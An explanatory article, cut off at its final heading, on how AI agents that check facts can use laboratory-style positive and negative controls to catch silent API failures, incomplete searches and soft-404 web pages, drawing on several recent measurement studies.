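# Positive and negative controls for AI agents that check facts in the outside world

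## What is a control, and why does an empty result need one?

In laboratory science, a control is an extra test whose correct result the experimenter already knows. It runs alongside the real tests and shows whether the method works on that day, with those materials. Laboratories depend on controls because a method that has stopped working often gives the same reading as a working method that has found nothing. AI agents have the same problem when they look up facts in databases, archives and web pages, and the same kind of control can help.

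In *“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, Rajiv Pant (2026) describes an agent that was asked to verify an event. It searched a chat workspace, got zero results, and wrongly reported that the event had never happened. One of its queries put a display name, including spaces, in a field that takes an ID, and the search service returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query produced so much output that it was saved to a file, which the agent never opened. The agent had run a control query to confirm that the search worked, but that query left out the malformed part, so it did not test the fault.

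An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, sending a request to an outside program, reading the response and deciding on the next step. Each exchange is a tool call, and the harness is the code that carries out the calls and returns the results to the model. Most of the outside programs are APIs (application programming interfaces), which take requests from software rather than from people. A filter is the part of a request that narrows the answer, say to one channel or one date. Web servers also attach a three-digit HTTP status code to every response. The code 200 means success, 404 means the server found nothing at the address, and most other codes in the 400s mean something else was wrong with the request.

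A *probe* is one query or fetch that an agent makes to learn a fact about the outside world. Many broken probes return an error, which gives the agent a sign of trouble, but the chat search did not. It was a *silent failure*, which *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. Reading such a response more carefully does not help much. In the faults that Dip and colleagues study, the response is well formed and self-consistent, and exposing the problem takes further queries to the same API.

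In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial people-search service for people of a certain seniority at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the seniority filter set to "vp", the service returned 28,417 results, and with "vice_president" it returned 0. Both responses had status 200 and no error field. The vendor's vocabulary doesn't include "vice_president", but the published specification allows any text in that field, so nothing blocked the query. An agent that had sent only the longer term would conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The fault is obvious when the two counts are compared, but an agent normally has only one and has to run another query to get the second.

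Controls are a systematic way to check that a probe works. A *positive control* is a query for something known to exist, which a working probe must find. A *negative control* is a query for something known not to exist, which a working probe must not find.

### Where controls come from

Both terms come from laboratory work, and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the method behind most laboratory tests for the COVID-19 virus, shows what they are for. PCR copies one chosen stretch of DNA. Under good conditions, each cycle of heating and cooling roughly doubles the amount, until a fluorescent dye makes it visible. A sample that lacks the stretch doesn't glow, but neither does one that contains it if the enzyme has degraded, a substance in the sample blocks the reaction, or a technician has left out a reagent. False positives can occur just as easily, because the method multiplies tiny amounts,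 and a speck of DNA from an earlier experiment can produce a glow in a sample that never contained the target. *Molecular Diagnostic Tools against SARS-CoV-2 in Poland in 2022* gives false-negative rates for the virus test that range from 3% to 41%, and an estimate of around 5% for false positives.

The standard precaution is to run samples with known contents on the same plate as the patients' samples. *MIQE 2.0* (Bustin, Ruijter and colleagues, 2025), the current guidelines for publishing quantitative PCR experiments, lists several of these controls as essential. The positive control contains the target sequence, ideally in the same kind of material as the real samples, because blood or soil may interfere with a reaction that works in clean water. The negative control contains other genetic material but not the target, so a signal from it suggests either contamination or a reaction that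 copies the wrong sequence. This control matters most when the target closely resembles another sequence, as in a test for a mutation, where the normal version of the gene may differ very little from the mutant. A third control, the no-template control or blank, contains water or buffer in place of the sample. A signal from the blank probably comes from contaminated reagents or spillover between samples.

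How a laboratory responds to a failed control depends on the stakes. For diagnostic tests, Bustin and colleagues advise laboratories not to report any result from a run whose blank shows a signal, and to repeat the analysis. Their rule of thumb for a negative control that shows amplification is that an unknown sample counts as positive only if its signal appears at least five cycles before the control's. If each cycle doubles the material, a five-cycle gap means a 32-fold difference in the starting amount.

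Blanks sometimes fail in real laboratories. *Real-time and digital PCR assays for the detection of Aspergillus DNA* reports tests for a mould at two centres, using a form of PCR that splits each sample into many partitions and counts those that light up. At one centre 3 of 72 water blanks tested positive, and at the other 5 of 28. The signals were faint, with at most two positive partitions per blank, but water should give none. At the second centre, 7 of 33 patients with no evidence of fungal disease also tested positive. With the second centre's rate of failed blanks, a laboratory that used one blank per run would see it pass about four times in five, so one clean blank is fairly weak evidence against an intermittent fault.

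A positive control in its own tube shows that the reagents worked, but not that the reaction could run in a particular patient's sample. Clinical laboratories therefore often test for an internal control in the same tube as the sample. This can be a human gene that any properly taken swab should contain, or a known template that staff add, preferably before they prepare the sample. Bustin and colleagues treat detection of the internal control as essential for a negative result, since without it the missing signal may be a technical failure. They make an exception for positive results. When a sample is full of the pathogen, the pathogen's copies can use up the reagents and leave none for the internal control, but the positive result still stands because it is itself evidence that the reaction ran.

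A control group in a clinical trial differs from a laboratory control. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, a control group serves to separate the effects of a treatment from everything else that could change a patient's condition, such as the natural course of the disease or the patient's own expectations. The trial is run to find out how those patients fare, whereas an experimenter knows in advance what result a laboratory control should give and uses it to test the method. The guidance also uses "positive control" for a group of patients who take a different, active drug, which can cause confusion. It does apply the laboratory's reasoning in one place. If a trial finds a new drug no worse than an old one, that is evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have told an effective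 drug from an ineffective one, because otherwise it would have found no difference whatever the drug did.

### Four ways a pair of controls can come out

One positive and one negative control can each pass or fail, which gives four combinations. *High Prevalence of Multi-Viral Co-Infections and Low Rabies Seropositivity in Stray Cats*, a study from Shenzhen, states the usual laboratory rule in numbers. An experiment is invalid unless its positive control gives a signal by PCR cycle 35 and its negative control gives none through cycle 40. The table shows why, first for a PCR sample and then for an agent that checks whether a record exists.

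| Positive control | Negative control | What follows for a PCR sample | What follows for an agent looking for a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes: target found | Passes: nothing found | Positive and negative results both count | "Found" and "not found" both count, for this source and this form of query |
| Fails: nothing found | Passes: nothing found | A negative result is worthless, since the reaction may not have run | "Not found" is worthless, since the probe misses a record that exists |
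| Passes: target found | Fails: something found | A positive result is worthless, since the signal may come from contamination or the wrong sequence | "Found" is worthless, since the probe also reports things that do not exist |
| Fails: nothing found | Fails: something found | Nothing counts; perhaps someone swapped the tubes, or two faults coincided | Nothing counts; perhaps the server reads a condition in reverse, or the response belongs to another query |

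The laboratory rule is slightly stricter than logic requires. If the positive control fails but a sample gives a strong signal, the signal may well be genuine. If the blank is contaminated but a sample gives no signal, the sample probably does lack the target, because the reaction was, if anything, too likely to give a signal. Laboratories mostly avoid these inferences because a failed control shows that something is wrong but not how far the fault extends. The case for strictness looks even stronger for an agent, since it can usually fix a query and resend it in seconds.

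In the chat workspace, the agent wants to know whether anyone posted about the event. For a positive control, it could search for a message that somebody has already seen there, using the same filter as its real search, as Pant insists. For a negative control, it could search for a string of random letters. With the display name in the ID field, both searches would have come back empty. This is the second row of the table, and the agent should have reported that the search was broken. The negative control alone would have wrongly suggested that the search worked, because a search that always returns nothing passes every negative control.

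A positive control does not catch the opposite fault, in which a query returns too many results. Dip and colleagues describe an agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples that match two conditions. The documentation gets the name of one filter slightly wrong, and the API ignores filters it does not recognise, so it counts every sample that matches the other condition. If the agent tests the query with a sample known to satisfy both conditions, the control passes because the inflated count includes that sample. The error is caught by a negative control, in which the agent gives the misnamed filter a value that no sample has. The count should then be zero, but the API returns the same large number as before. Dip and colleagues tried 15 public research APIs, and 10 of them answered at least one plausible but wrong filter name with status 200 and the full unfiltered count.

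The positive control protects against a false "not found" and the negative control protects against a false "found", so neither can replace the other.

### Inspecting a hit and inspecting a zero

An empty result needs a control more than a hit does, because a reader can check a hit by looking at it. If an agent reports a duplicate at line 240 of a file, as in Pant's example, the reader can open the file to that line. An empty result gives the reader nothing to open, and it looks the same whether the search was sound or broken. The agent may report it just as fluently in either case. The agent's record of its work helps only if it shows the search terms, the filters, and how much of the source the search covered.

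Pant also describes a false "found" that inspection corrected. An inventory note had listed two files as stale copies of articles already on the web and queued them for deletion. The titles, dates and web addresses in the files were consistent with that. But the files also carried a draft status and an explicit notice not to publish, and a later check found neither article in a listing of 454 published posts. The two drafts, about 16,000 words in total, survived because someone went back to the sources. If the note had instead wrongly reported that no such drafts existed, it would not have listed any files to recheck.

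The objection goes too far because many probes return nothing a reader can inspect. The catalogue in Dip and colleagues' experiments returns only a count, so an agent cannot test a filter by reading the records behind the number. A bare "yes" or a success code also leaves nothing to inspect. Even when the records are available, somebody has to read them, and a list of a hundred thousand plausible entries discourages that. Li and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous than the false zero, because a careful reader may suspect an empty result but not a large and well-formed one. Which mistake does more harm surely depends on how the result is used, since a false zero may lead someone to deny a real event and an inflated count may go straight into a report. But nobody can check a count or a yes-or-no answer by looking at the hit, so a "found" of this kind needs a negative control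 as much as a "not found" needs a positive one.

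## How does an API return a normal-looking answer to the wrong question?

When a server cannot interpret part of a request, it can reject the request, treat that part as a condition that no record meets, or ignore it. Only rejection produces an error. The people-search service that Li and colleagues tested either matched no records or ignored the part it couldn't interpret, depending on which filter contained the mistake. All four searches in the set that includes "vp" and "vice_president" returned status 200 and no error field.

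| Seniority filter | Company-size filter | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The vendor writes ranges with a comma, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees. The third query used a hyphen instead and returned 160,884 people, the same number as the fourth query, which had no size filter. The server evidently ignored the filter. Only 28,417 people match the intended range, so more than four in five of the results fall outside it.

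The second query produced a *silent empty*, in which the server misinterpreted the query and returned zero results instead of an error. The third produced a *silent drop*, in which the server ignored a filter and returned a larger, plausible result. Li and colleagues saw only the responses, not the vendor's code, but the difference probably comes from how the server handles each field. It can compare a seniority term directly with its records, so an unknown term matches nobody. It must first split a range into two numbers, and if that fails, the code may continue without the filter. An agent therefore cannot tell from how one filter fails how another will.

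An agent also cannot assume that filter terms that work with one vendor will work with another. At a second vendor, "vp" returned zero results, and the only seniority terms that worked were "junior", "senior" and "executive". The same vendor's department filter accepted "hr" but returned nothing for "human_resources", "finance" or "engineering", and its email filter accepted "valid" but not "VALID". Li and colleagues found these terms by trial and error, so the vendor may accept others that they did not try.

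A third fault is *silent coercion*, in which the server interprets a value differently than the caller intended. If the people-search server had read "51-200" as "51 or more", the count would have matched neither the correct query nor the unfiltered one. Coercion is hard to confirm on a live service because the data may change between two queries. Li and colleagues discarded 37 test calls on five services that gave different results when they sent the same query twice, and 17 of those calls had looked like coercion.

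In a *semantic downgrade*, the caller weakens the request before sending it. One car-listing service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When Li and colleagues asked language models to find certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts, and the service returned 21 plausible listings. Li and colleagues count this as a silent failure because the incomplete description led the models to ask for the wrong thing. Dip and colleagues' definition excludes it because the server answered the query it received. Detecting the error requires comparing the query with the original task, since the filter works and comparing responses does not expose the problem.

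### Rules that software can check

Whether a mistaken request returns an error depends a good deal on how the provider has written down the rules. Many providers publish an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of the requests an API accepts. For each parameter (a named input, such as a filter), the document can specify a list of permitted values, a text pattern, a format such as a date, or a numeric limit, all of which software can check. The provider can also put the rule in a free-text description, which only a reader can follow. One provider's description of its department filter gives only one of the eighteen terms that work, "executive".

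Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 OpenAPI documents from a public directory. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of permitted values, and only 15.2% had any rule that software could check. Some of the remaining 85%, such as fields for free-text search, need no such rule. The problem is clearer in the 40.1% of documents that stated at least one rule in prose but left it out of the machine-readable part. This figure still overstates how often an agent would meet the problem, because the average document describes nearly 300 parameters, and only 0.3% of all parameters had their permitted values listed only in prose.

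The same audit, run on 469 endpoints (single addresses that each answer one kind of request) on a commercial service, found gaps in fewer descriptions, 20.9%, but prose-only vocabularies were eight times as common, at 2.4% of parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that many public API documents are generated automatically from source code, a process that copies the list of permitted values, while people who write descriptions for agents tend to put the list in a sentence. If so, prose-only vocabularies may be more common in tools made for agents than in public APIs generally.

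They then sent calls to live services from 27 vendors, deliberately introducing mistakes a language model might make, such as a synonym, a different separator, a capital letter, a number outside the limits or a misspelt parameter name. They scored 219 calls on 71 parameters. Excluding calls that the server interpreted correctly despite the alteration, all 111 calls that broke a rule software could check returned an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

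The pattern comes from a validator, a program that compares each request with the published rules before passing it on. All the calls went through the validator run by Monid, a company that gives customers access to many vendors' APIs through one account. If the rules list the permitted company sizes as "1-10", "11-50" and so on, the validator returns an error for any value not on the list. If the rules require only text, any text passes, and the vendor's server has to deal with it. Monid's validator returned 110 of the 111 honest errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. Every silent failure came from a vendor's server, after the request had passed validation.

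This makes the 111 of 111 less impressive, because a validator that enforces a set of rules will, almost by design, catch every violation of them. The result does not show what the vendors would have done with the same bad values. An API with no validator in front of it could publish a list of permitted values and still ignore a wrong one. The 44 of 61 is more informative because it reflects the vendors' own behaviour. Even Monid's validator had gaps. When Li and colleagues sent five endpoints a parameter that was not in the published description, one rejected it and four ignored it.

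The validator's errors were also much more useful than the vendors'. All 113 rejections from Monid named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, so an agent could correct the query at once. All 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which doesn't show an agent what to correct.

Li and colleagues could test only read-only endpoints that were available through Monid and cost at most two cents a call, and for which their program could construct a valid request. The 27 vendors are therefore not a random sample, and the rate of 44 in 61 should not be applied to APIs in general. The researchers also left out 42 parameters because even a valid value did not change the results. Some of those may be filters that the server always ignores. If so, the true rate of silent failure is higher.

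All the authors disclose ties to Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors rather than well on Monid, but Monid's validator caught nearly every mistake that software could check, which is favourable to the company. The audit of public documents does not depend on Monid, and the authors have released their code and an identifier for every call.

### Fifteen research databases

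Ten of the 15 research APIs that Dip and colleagues tried ignored a filter that the caller had misnamed through an ordinary mistake. For example, to search for human genes in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a caller has to write "human[orgn]" inside the search text. A caller who sends "organism=human" as a separate parameter gets all the genes that match the rest of the search, which in the test was 37,885 instead of 1,567.

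The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 records, 691 times the correct count of 4,225. iNaturalist, which collects sightings of plants and animals, returned 18,185 records instead of 11,212, less than twice the correct count. The size of the error depends mainly on how many records the ignored filter should have removed, so it is a poor measure of the API's quality. The smaller error may well be more harmful, because a reader has less reason to doubt it.

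A correctly named filter can fail too. When the value contained a typo, such as a malformed year or date, three APIs ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count. On Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers, this made the count 19 to 40 times too large. Five other APIs applied the bad value as written, which usually gave zero results. Dip and colleagues class this as correct behaviour, but Li and colleagues' test would class such a zero as a silent empty if the correctly spelt value returned records. Dip and colleagues' classification is reasonable where the field accepts any text or number, because the server cannot detect the typo, but the agent still gets a false zero. Either classification leaves the overall tally unchanged, since all five APIs also ignored misnamed filters.

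The remaining fault concerned page size. APIs usually return long lists in pages and limit how many records a page can hold. When asked for more than the limit, six of the 14 APIs that Dip and colleagues could test returned fewer records than requested, with status 200 and no error. An agent might take that page for the whole list, though it can catch the mistake if the response also gives the total number of matches. This was the only fault at ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. Including this fault, 11 APIs had at least one silent failure.

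These calls did not pass through Monid, so the results support the finding that servers themselves often let mistakes through. They do not measure how often this happens in everyday use, because Dip and colleagues chose the mistakes and counted an API as failing if it let any of them through. A large public API can be strict, since OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA returned an error in all three kinds of test.

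### Why servers ignore what they do not recognise

Some servers drop filters on purpose. FHIR, an HL7 standard for exchanging health records, recommends that servers ignore search parameters they do not recognize or support. One reason is that programs between the caller and the server may add parameters, which would cause a strict server to reject a valid search. If a search instead contains an unknown value, such as a diagnostic code the server does not recognize, the server should run the search and return an empty set, giving an error only if the value is malformed. A server that follows these recommendations will therefore return extra records when a filter name is misspelt, but an empty set when a code is unknown.

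HL7 requires the server to include in its response a link listing the parameters it actually used, which lets the client detect a dropped filter. The client must check that list where necessary. It can also send the header "Prefer: handling=strict" to request an error for any unknown parameter. Servers should honour that request but do not have to, so the client still has to read the link to be sure that no filter was dropped.

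In the discussion thread *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), Chris Moesel argued that FHIR's default of ignoring unsupported parameters is dangerous in healthcare, and that a server which cannot provide what the client asked for should make that very clear. For example, if a server ignored the filter that limits a search to confirmed diagnoses, the results could include diagnoses that doctors had already ruled out. The case for leniency depends on the client's programmer having read the standard and written code to compare the parameters sent with those the server reports using. An agent that sees only the returned records cannot make this comparison.

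### Information lost before it reaches the agent

Agents often reach an API through a wrapper, code that presents the API to the model as a tool and passes back some or all of the response. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes the wrapper as one link in a chain from the underlying database through the API to the agent. The study used ToolUniverse, a platform that connects language models to scientific databases and software. A language model compared documentation, websites and code to find places where information might be lost, and the team then ran test queries through an agent. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases on 15 scientific resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

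Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The team could not determine the origin of three, and the rest came from the resource itself or the agent. The most common problem was missing data or fields. BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, supplies scores for how complete and how contaminated each genome is, but the wrapper leaves them out, so the agent cannot tell a good genome from a poor one. ClinVar collects laboratories' judgements on whether genetic variants cause disease. Its wrapper drops the field that shows which of those judgements count towards the overall classification.

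A limit that does little harm in the API can lead an agent to make a false claim, a problem Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. For example, searches of EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 structures from electron microscopy, return at most 1,000 rows. If more than 1,000 structures match and the agent presents those rows as all the matches, it makes a false claim about the archive.

The agent caused comparatively few of the failures. In one case, it had to find clinical trials with violations of FDAAA 801, a US law on reporting trial results, but it searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" when the correct search term was "FDAAA 801", and got no results. In another, it mistook a genomics tool's score of 500 for a raw count. The score is −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely a signal is to be a false positive, so 500 means a q of 10⁻⁵⁰.

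Singh and colleagues point out that the 91 failures in 198 cases are not a failure rate, because the test cases came from a search for likely problems. The paper also describes the 15 resources as a random selection in one place and as chosen for their documented candidate failures in another. Its broad definition of failure includes functions that exist on a website but not in the API, such as the KEGG database's pathway-mapping tools. An agent that looks for such a function may notice that it is missing, but a dropped field is harder to notice, and the agent can't recover it by rephrasing the query.

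### Records the search cannot reach

A correct query can also return a false zero if the search covers less than the agent assumes. Search services usually work from an index, a separate copy of the data arranged for fast lookup, which may lag behind the original. Atlassian's *Search and reconcile* describes this delay in Jira, software for tracking tasks and bugs, which it calls issues. After someone changes an issue, a search may return outdated data for a few seconds to minutes, with bulk edits taking longest. In the forum post *JQL Search Returns No Results Immediately After IssueCreatedEvent*, a developer reports that searches sometimes returned nothing just after an issue was created, and that waiting two or three seconds solved the problem.

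Code that once worked can start missing recent changes when the API it calls is replaced. According to the Atlassian issue-tracker entry *Add an option to reconcileIssues all the issues from a project*, the old search API always reflected the latest changes and the new one does not. A caller can request up-to-date results for up to 50 issues at a time by naming them, but this helps only if it already knows which issues have changed. A positive control that searches for an issue from last month would pass even if the search missed one from ten seconds ago.

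Permissions can hide records from a search. The code-hosting site GitHub lets a caller search several repositories (project folders) at once. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*, if the caller has access to only some of them, the response contains results from those and no message about the others. An agent could search two repositories for a function, get results from one, and wrongly conclude that the other does not contain it.

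Requests for a single private item can be just as misleading. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that a caller who requests a private repository without proper authentication gets a 404 ("not found") instead of a 403 ("forbidden"), because a 403 would confirm that the repository exists. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, mentions this practice as an option for any server. Although a 404 is an error code, an agent checking for a repository may conclude from it that the repository doesn't exist, when the cause may only be an expired access token.

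Databases can apply the same kind of restriction below the API. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes how an administrator can set, for each user, which rows of a table a normal query returns. Two users can then send identical queries and get different counts, each correct for the rows that user may see. A control works here only if it uses the same credentials as the real query and looks for a record in the same restricted area.

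Other limits apply to everyone. GitHub's code search covers only files smaller than 384 KB on the default branch, which is usually the main version of a project. A search looks through at most 4,000 matching repositories and returns at most 1,000 results. When a search runs out of time, GitHub does give a warning. It returns the matches found so far and sets a field called "incomplete_results" to true. The results may still be complete, but the agent knows that the search stopped early.

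### Throttling that looks like a rejection

Servers also throttle callers, which means they limit how many requests a caller may send in a given time. The usual status code for this is 429 (too many requests), but one vendor in Li and colleagues' tests returned a bare 400, the code for a faulty request. An agent that sends valid queries too quickly to such a service may conclude that its filter is wrong, change it, and end up with a worse query.

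GitHub may respond to excess requests with status code 429 or 403, and it also uses 403 for some permission problems. An agent can tell a rate limit from a permission problem by reading the rest of the response. When the caller has exceeded a rate limit, either a header shows that no requests remain or an error message gives the reason, depending on the limit. A wrapper that passes on only the status code would remove that information.

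When an API returns a 400 with no explanation, the agent has to retry the call to tell a real rejection from throttling. Li and colleagues waited four seconds between requests and repeated every call that returned a code in the 400s, reasoning that a real rejection would recur and throttling would clear. Without this step, they would have counted some throttled calls as honest errors and made the vendors look more reliable than they were. The method works only if the agent waits long enough, because a call repeated while the rate limit still applies will fail again and look like a real rejection.

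## When is a fetched web page not the page that was asked for?

Web pages, like APIs, can fail without returning an error code. A server can return status 200 with a login screen, an error message or a page about something else, and an agent that checks only the code will mistake that text for the page it requested. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used a language model to sort 4,560 responses with status 200 into seven types.

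| What the response contained | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | An article, a product page or a listing | 3,575 |
| Application shell | Menus and a footer around a product list that only says "Loading" | 354 |
| Error or substitute page | The site's homepage in place of an article | 341 |
| Bot challenge | A captcha, or a script that tests whether the visitor is a person | 159 |
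| Block page | A notice that the site does not serve the visitor's location | 83 |
| Parked domain or placeholder | A hosting company's default page | 27 |
| Consent wall | A publisher's privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

The shells come from sites that send an almost empty frame and then run a script in the visitor's browser to load the text. A program that downloads the page without running the script gets only the frame. The number of substitute pages is somewhat inflated because 172 of the responses were to addresses Zhang had made up as a test.

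Any of the last six types can lead a fact-checking agent to a false "not found". If the agent looks for a claim in a captcha page, it won't find it, and it may report that the source does not support the claim.

### How common the problem is

Zhang fetched 10,307 addresses over three days in October 2026, of which 7,293 were real pages. The real pages came from popular websites, from the lists of links that some sites publish for language models (llms.txt files), and from the citations in ExpertQA, a collection of AI-written answers to experts' questions. Zhang fetched each page with both a *static fetch*, which downloads the page without running its scripts, and a *rendered fetch*, which loads it in a browser that runs them.

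The static fetch got status 200 for 60.2% of the pages, and 20.9% of those responses lacked the main content. That share ranged from 9.8% for the llms.txt links to 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites. Zhang had limited the llms.txt links to sites with links known to work. A response also counted as unusable if it kept less than half of the sentences and numerical facts in the rendered version. Few pages lost more than half, but 17.3% of the pages with content in both the static and rendered versions lost more than a tenth.

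Zhang's labelling method makes these figures less certain than they look. A language model from DeepSeek assigned the types from the address, the title and the first 3,000 characters of text. Claude, a model from another company, then reviewed 300 items without seeing those labels, mostly from excerpts of about 500 characters. Zhang labelled 60 of the reviewed pages by hand and agreed with Claude on whether the page was usable in 47 of the 57 cases that could be decided. Zhang then discussed the ten disagreements with Claude and settled them all in Claude's favour. Several of those corrections sound reasonable, since in six cases Zhang had judged the rendered page or the live site instead of the static text. But the initial agreement in 47 of 57 cases is the only independent human check on the labels.

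The reviewed items came from a fifth of the sites. The estimate for those sites was 20.0% after the review, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3% to 27.7%. The automatic labels had given 25.5% for the same sites, so the review found that the labels were too harsh. The 20.0% does not confirm the 20.9%, because the two figures cover different pages. If the labels were equally harsh on the other sites, the share for all pages would be about 16%.

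The rate also depends heavily on which sites an agent visits. Among the cited sources, four hosts (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) accounted for 67% of the block and challenge pages. All the fetches came from one network location, and Zhang expects the shares to differ from another location or in another week.

### Requesting a page that does not exist

A *soft 404* occurs when a server answers a request for a missing page with a success code and some other page. *Sic Transit Gloria Telae* (Bar-Yossef, Broder and colleagues, 2004) presents a test for soft 404s that amounts to a negative control. The test relies on redirects, which are instructions from a server to fetch a different address.

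1. Fetch the page. If the server returns an error, takes more than ten seconds to respond, or redirects more than 20 times, the page is dead.
2. Otherwise, replace the last part of the address with 25 random letters and fetch that. If this request fails, the server does report missing pages, so the original page is alive.
3. If the made-up address returns a page, compare the number of redirects in the two fetches. If the numbers differ, the server treats the two addresses differently, so the original page is alive.
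4. If the numbers match, compare where the fetches ended. If they reached the same address, or pages with nearly identical text, the original page is a soft 404. If not, it is alive.

The made-up address is a safe control because almost certainly no real file has that name. In a directory of N files, the chance that the name matches one is at most N/26²⁵, which for a million files is less than one in 10²⁹.

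If the server returns a page for the random name, the negative control has failed, and a 200 from that server is no evidence that a page exists. The agent can still judge whether the requested page exists by comparing the response for that page with the response for the random name. Laboratories make a similar comparison when they accept a sample whose signal appears well before the negative control's.

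Each comparison handles a case that the others would get wrong. Requests for eurosport.de went through two redirects to reach a valid page, while a made-up address on the same site went through three and ended at the same page. Without counting redirects, the real address would have looked like a soft 404. Amazon redirected every missing page to a different address, so only comparing the text could show that the pages were the same. The texts need only be nearly identical because some servers insert the requested address into the error message.

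The random name has to go in the same directory as the real page because large sites often run different servers for different directories. On ibm.com, a made-up name at the top level returned a 404, but a made-up name under ibm.com/us returned the US homepage. An agent checking a page under ibm.com/us with a control at the top level would have wrongly concluded that missing pages under ibm.com/us return a 404.

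The test does not work on a site's homepage. For example, cnn.de redirected visitors to n-tv.de, and so did every made-up address on cnn.de, so the test could not tell the working homepage from a missing page. Bar-Yossef and colleagues therefore treat a homepage as alive whenever it loads. This exemption lets through parked domains, whose registration has lapsed and whose names somebody else has bought to show advertising. The control shows that the new owner's server returns a page for any address, but it cannot show whether the homepage still belongs to the original site. An agent that loads a company's homepage to check whether the company still exists could be misled by a parked domain.

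The test can also mark a live page as missing if the server's bot defences answer both requests with a captcha, because the two pages then match. The match shows that the server treated the requests alike, but not why. *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (2015), a study of web pages that readers had annotated, used a similar comparison to detect pages behind a login as well as missing ones. It counted a page as a soft error if at least 93% of its content matched the comparison page. Such a match gives an agent good reason to distrust the response, but not enough evidence to report that the page is gone.

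### How often servers return soft 404s

The 2004 paper gives more than one figure for the share of dead links that were soft. The figure in its introduction is more than 15%. In the results, 205 of the 1,244 dead links on a random sample of live pages were soft (about 16%). When the program followed random chains of links from the same pages, it found 50,059 dead links, of which 5,825 were soft (just under 12%). The chains covered more of the web but may have counted some links repeatedly, so the two results do not contradict each other. Zhang cites the paper for a figure of about 29%, which does not appear in it. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011), which used part of the same test, found that 3.25% of its pages failed openly and 0.36% were soft 404s, so roughly a tenth of the failures were soft.

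Figures per site instead measure how often an agent will meet a server that returns 200 even for pages that don't exist. In Zhang's measurement, 13.1% of the sites that answered a request for a random address returned 200. *Soft-404 Pages, A Crawling Problem* (Prieto, Álvarez and Cacheda, 2014) put the share of servers at 7.35%. The samples differ, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the practice has spread. Zhang's figure may also be too low, because a site that returns a 404 for one made-up address may still return soft 404s in another directory.

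An agent cannot always recognise a soft 404 by reading it. Of the 172 responses to made-up addresses, the labelling model classified 98 as error or substitute pages, 32 as shells and 28 as ordinary content. A homepage or product listing is a normal page, and is the wrong response only because the agent asked for something else. Checking for a redirect to the homepage does not help much, since only 42 of the responses involved one.

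### Cheap checks and models that read the page

Zhang compared several detectors on 99 unusable and 195 usable responses from the reviewed sample. The unusable ones included 31 responses to made-up addresses, so the table also shows how many of the 68 from real addresses each detector caught.

| Detector | Unusable responses caught | Unusable real pages caught | Usable pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
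| Short text | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| Similarity to a random-address response | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Redirect to the homepage | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| These three checks combined | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| Language model with instructions only | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| Trained text classifier | 91% | 87% | 13% |
| Small language model trained for the task | 82% | 82% | 13% |

The random-address control caught 97% of the made-up addresses but only 7% of the unusable real pages. It can flag a page only if the site returns 200 for made-up addresses, and most of the unusable pages were shells or challenges on sites that don't. It also could not catch anything on the hosts of the cited sources, because Zhang did not send random addresses to them. The control is a good test of whether a page exists, but it was not meant to show whether an existing page has arrived complete.

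The combined check relies mostly on text length, flagging any page with fewer than 930 characters. Nine of the 14 failures it missed were shells that lacked the requested content but had enough menus, search-engine text or licence notices to pass the limit. A length limit will also flag a page that is short but complete, such as a one-line text file, so a flagged page needs a second look before it is judged a failure.

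The language model that had only instructions, Qwen3-32B, recognised only a third of the shells and labelled most of the rest as content. Agents that rely on reading the page to notice a fault may make the same mistake. However, Qwen3-32B is an open model from 2025, and a current frontier model may well do better.

The text classifier, which looks for words and character sequences that indicate a failure, caught more failures than the simple checks but raised more than twice as many false alarms. On cited sources it wrongly flagged 27% of usable pages. When Zhang adjusted each detector to a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on this sample, the combined check caught 84% of unusable responses, the trained language model 76% and the classifier 69%. The ranking could change in a larger test, because the sample had only 99 unusable responses and nearly a third of them came from made-up addresses,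 which favor the simple checks. On this evidence, though, an agent gains little by replacing the simple checks with a trained model.

Rendering recovered the main content of 75% of shells, but it took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, against 1.6 for a static fetch. It also fails when sites block or challenge the automated browser, or when pages do not finish loading. In a simulation on 920 pages, rendering every page produced usable content for 80.3% of them and took an average of 20.6 seconds per page. Rendering only the pages that the combined check flagged cut the average to 5.8 seconds. It also raised the share with usable content to 81.4%, because it kept some static pages that the browser would have lost. However, 7.8% of the pages were unusable and went through unflagged. The simulation relies on the automatic labels, which are harsh, and this affects its exact percentages.

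### How the error reaches a conclusion

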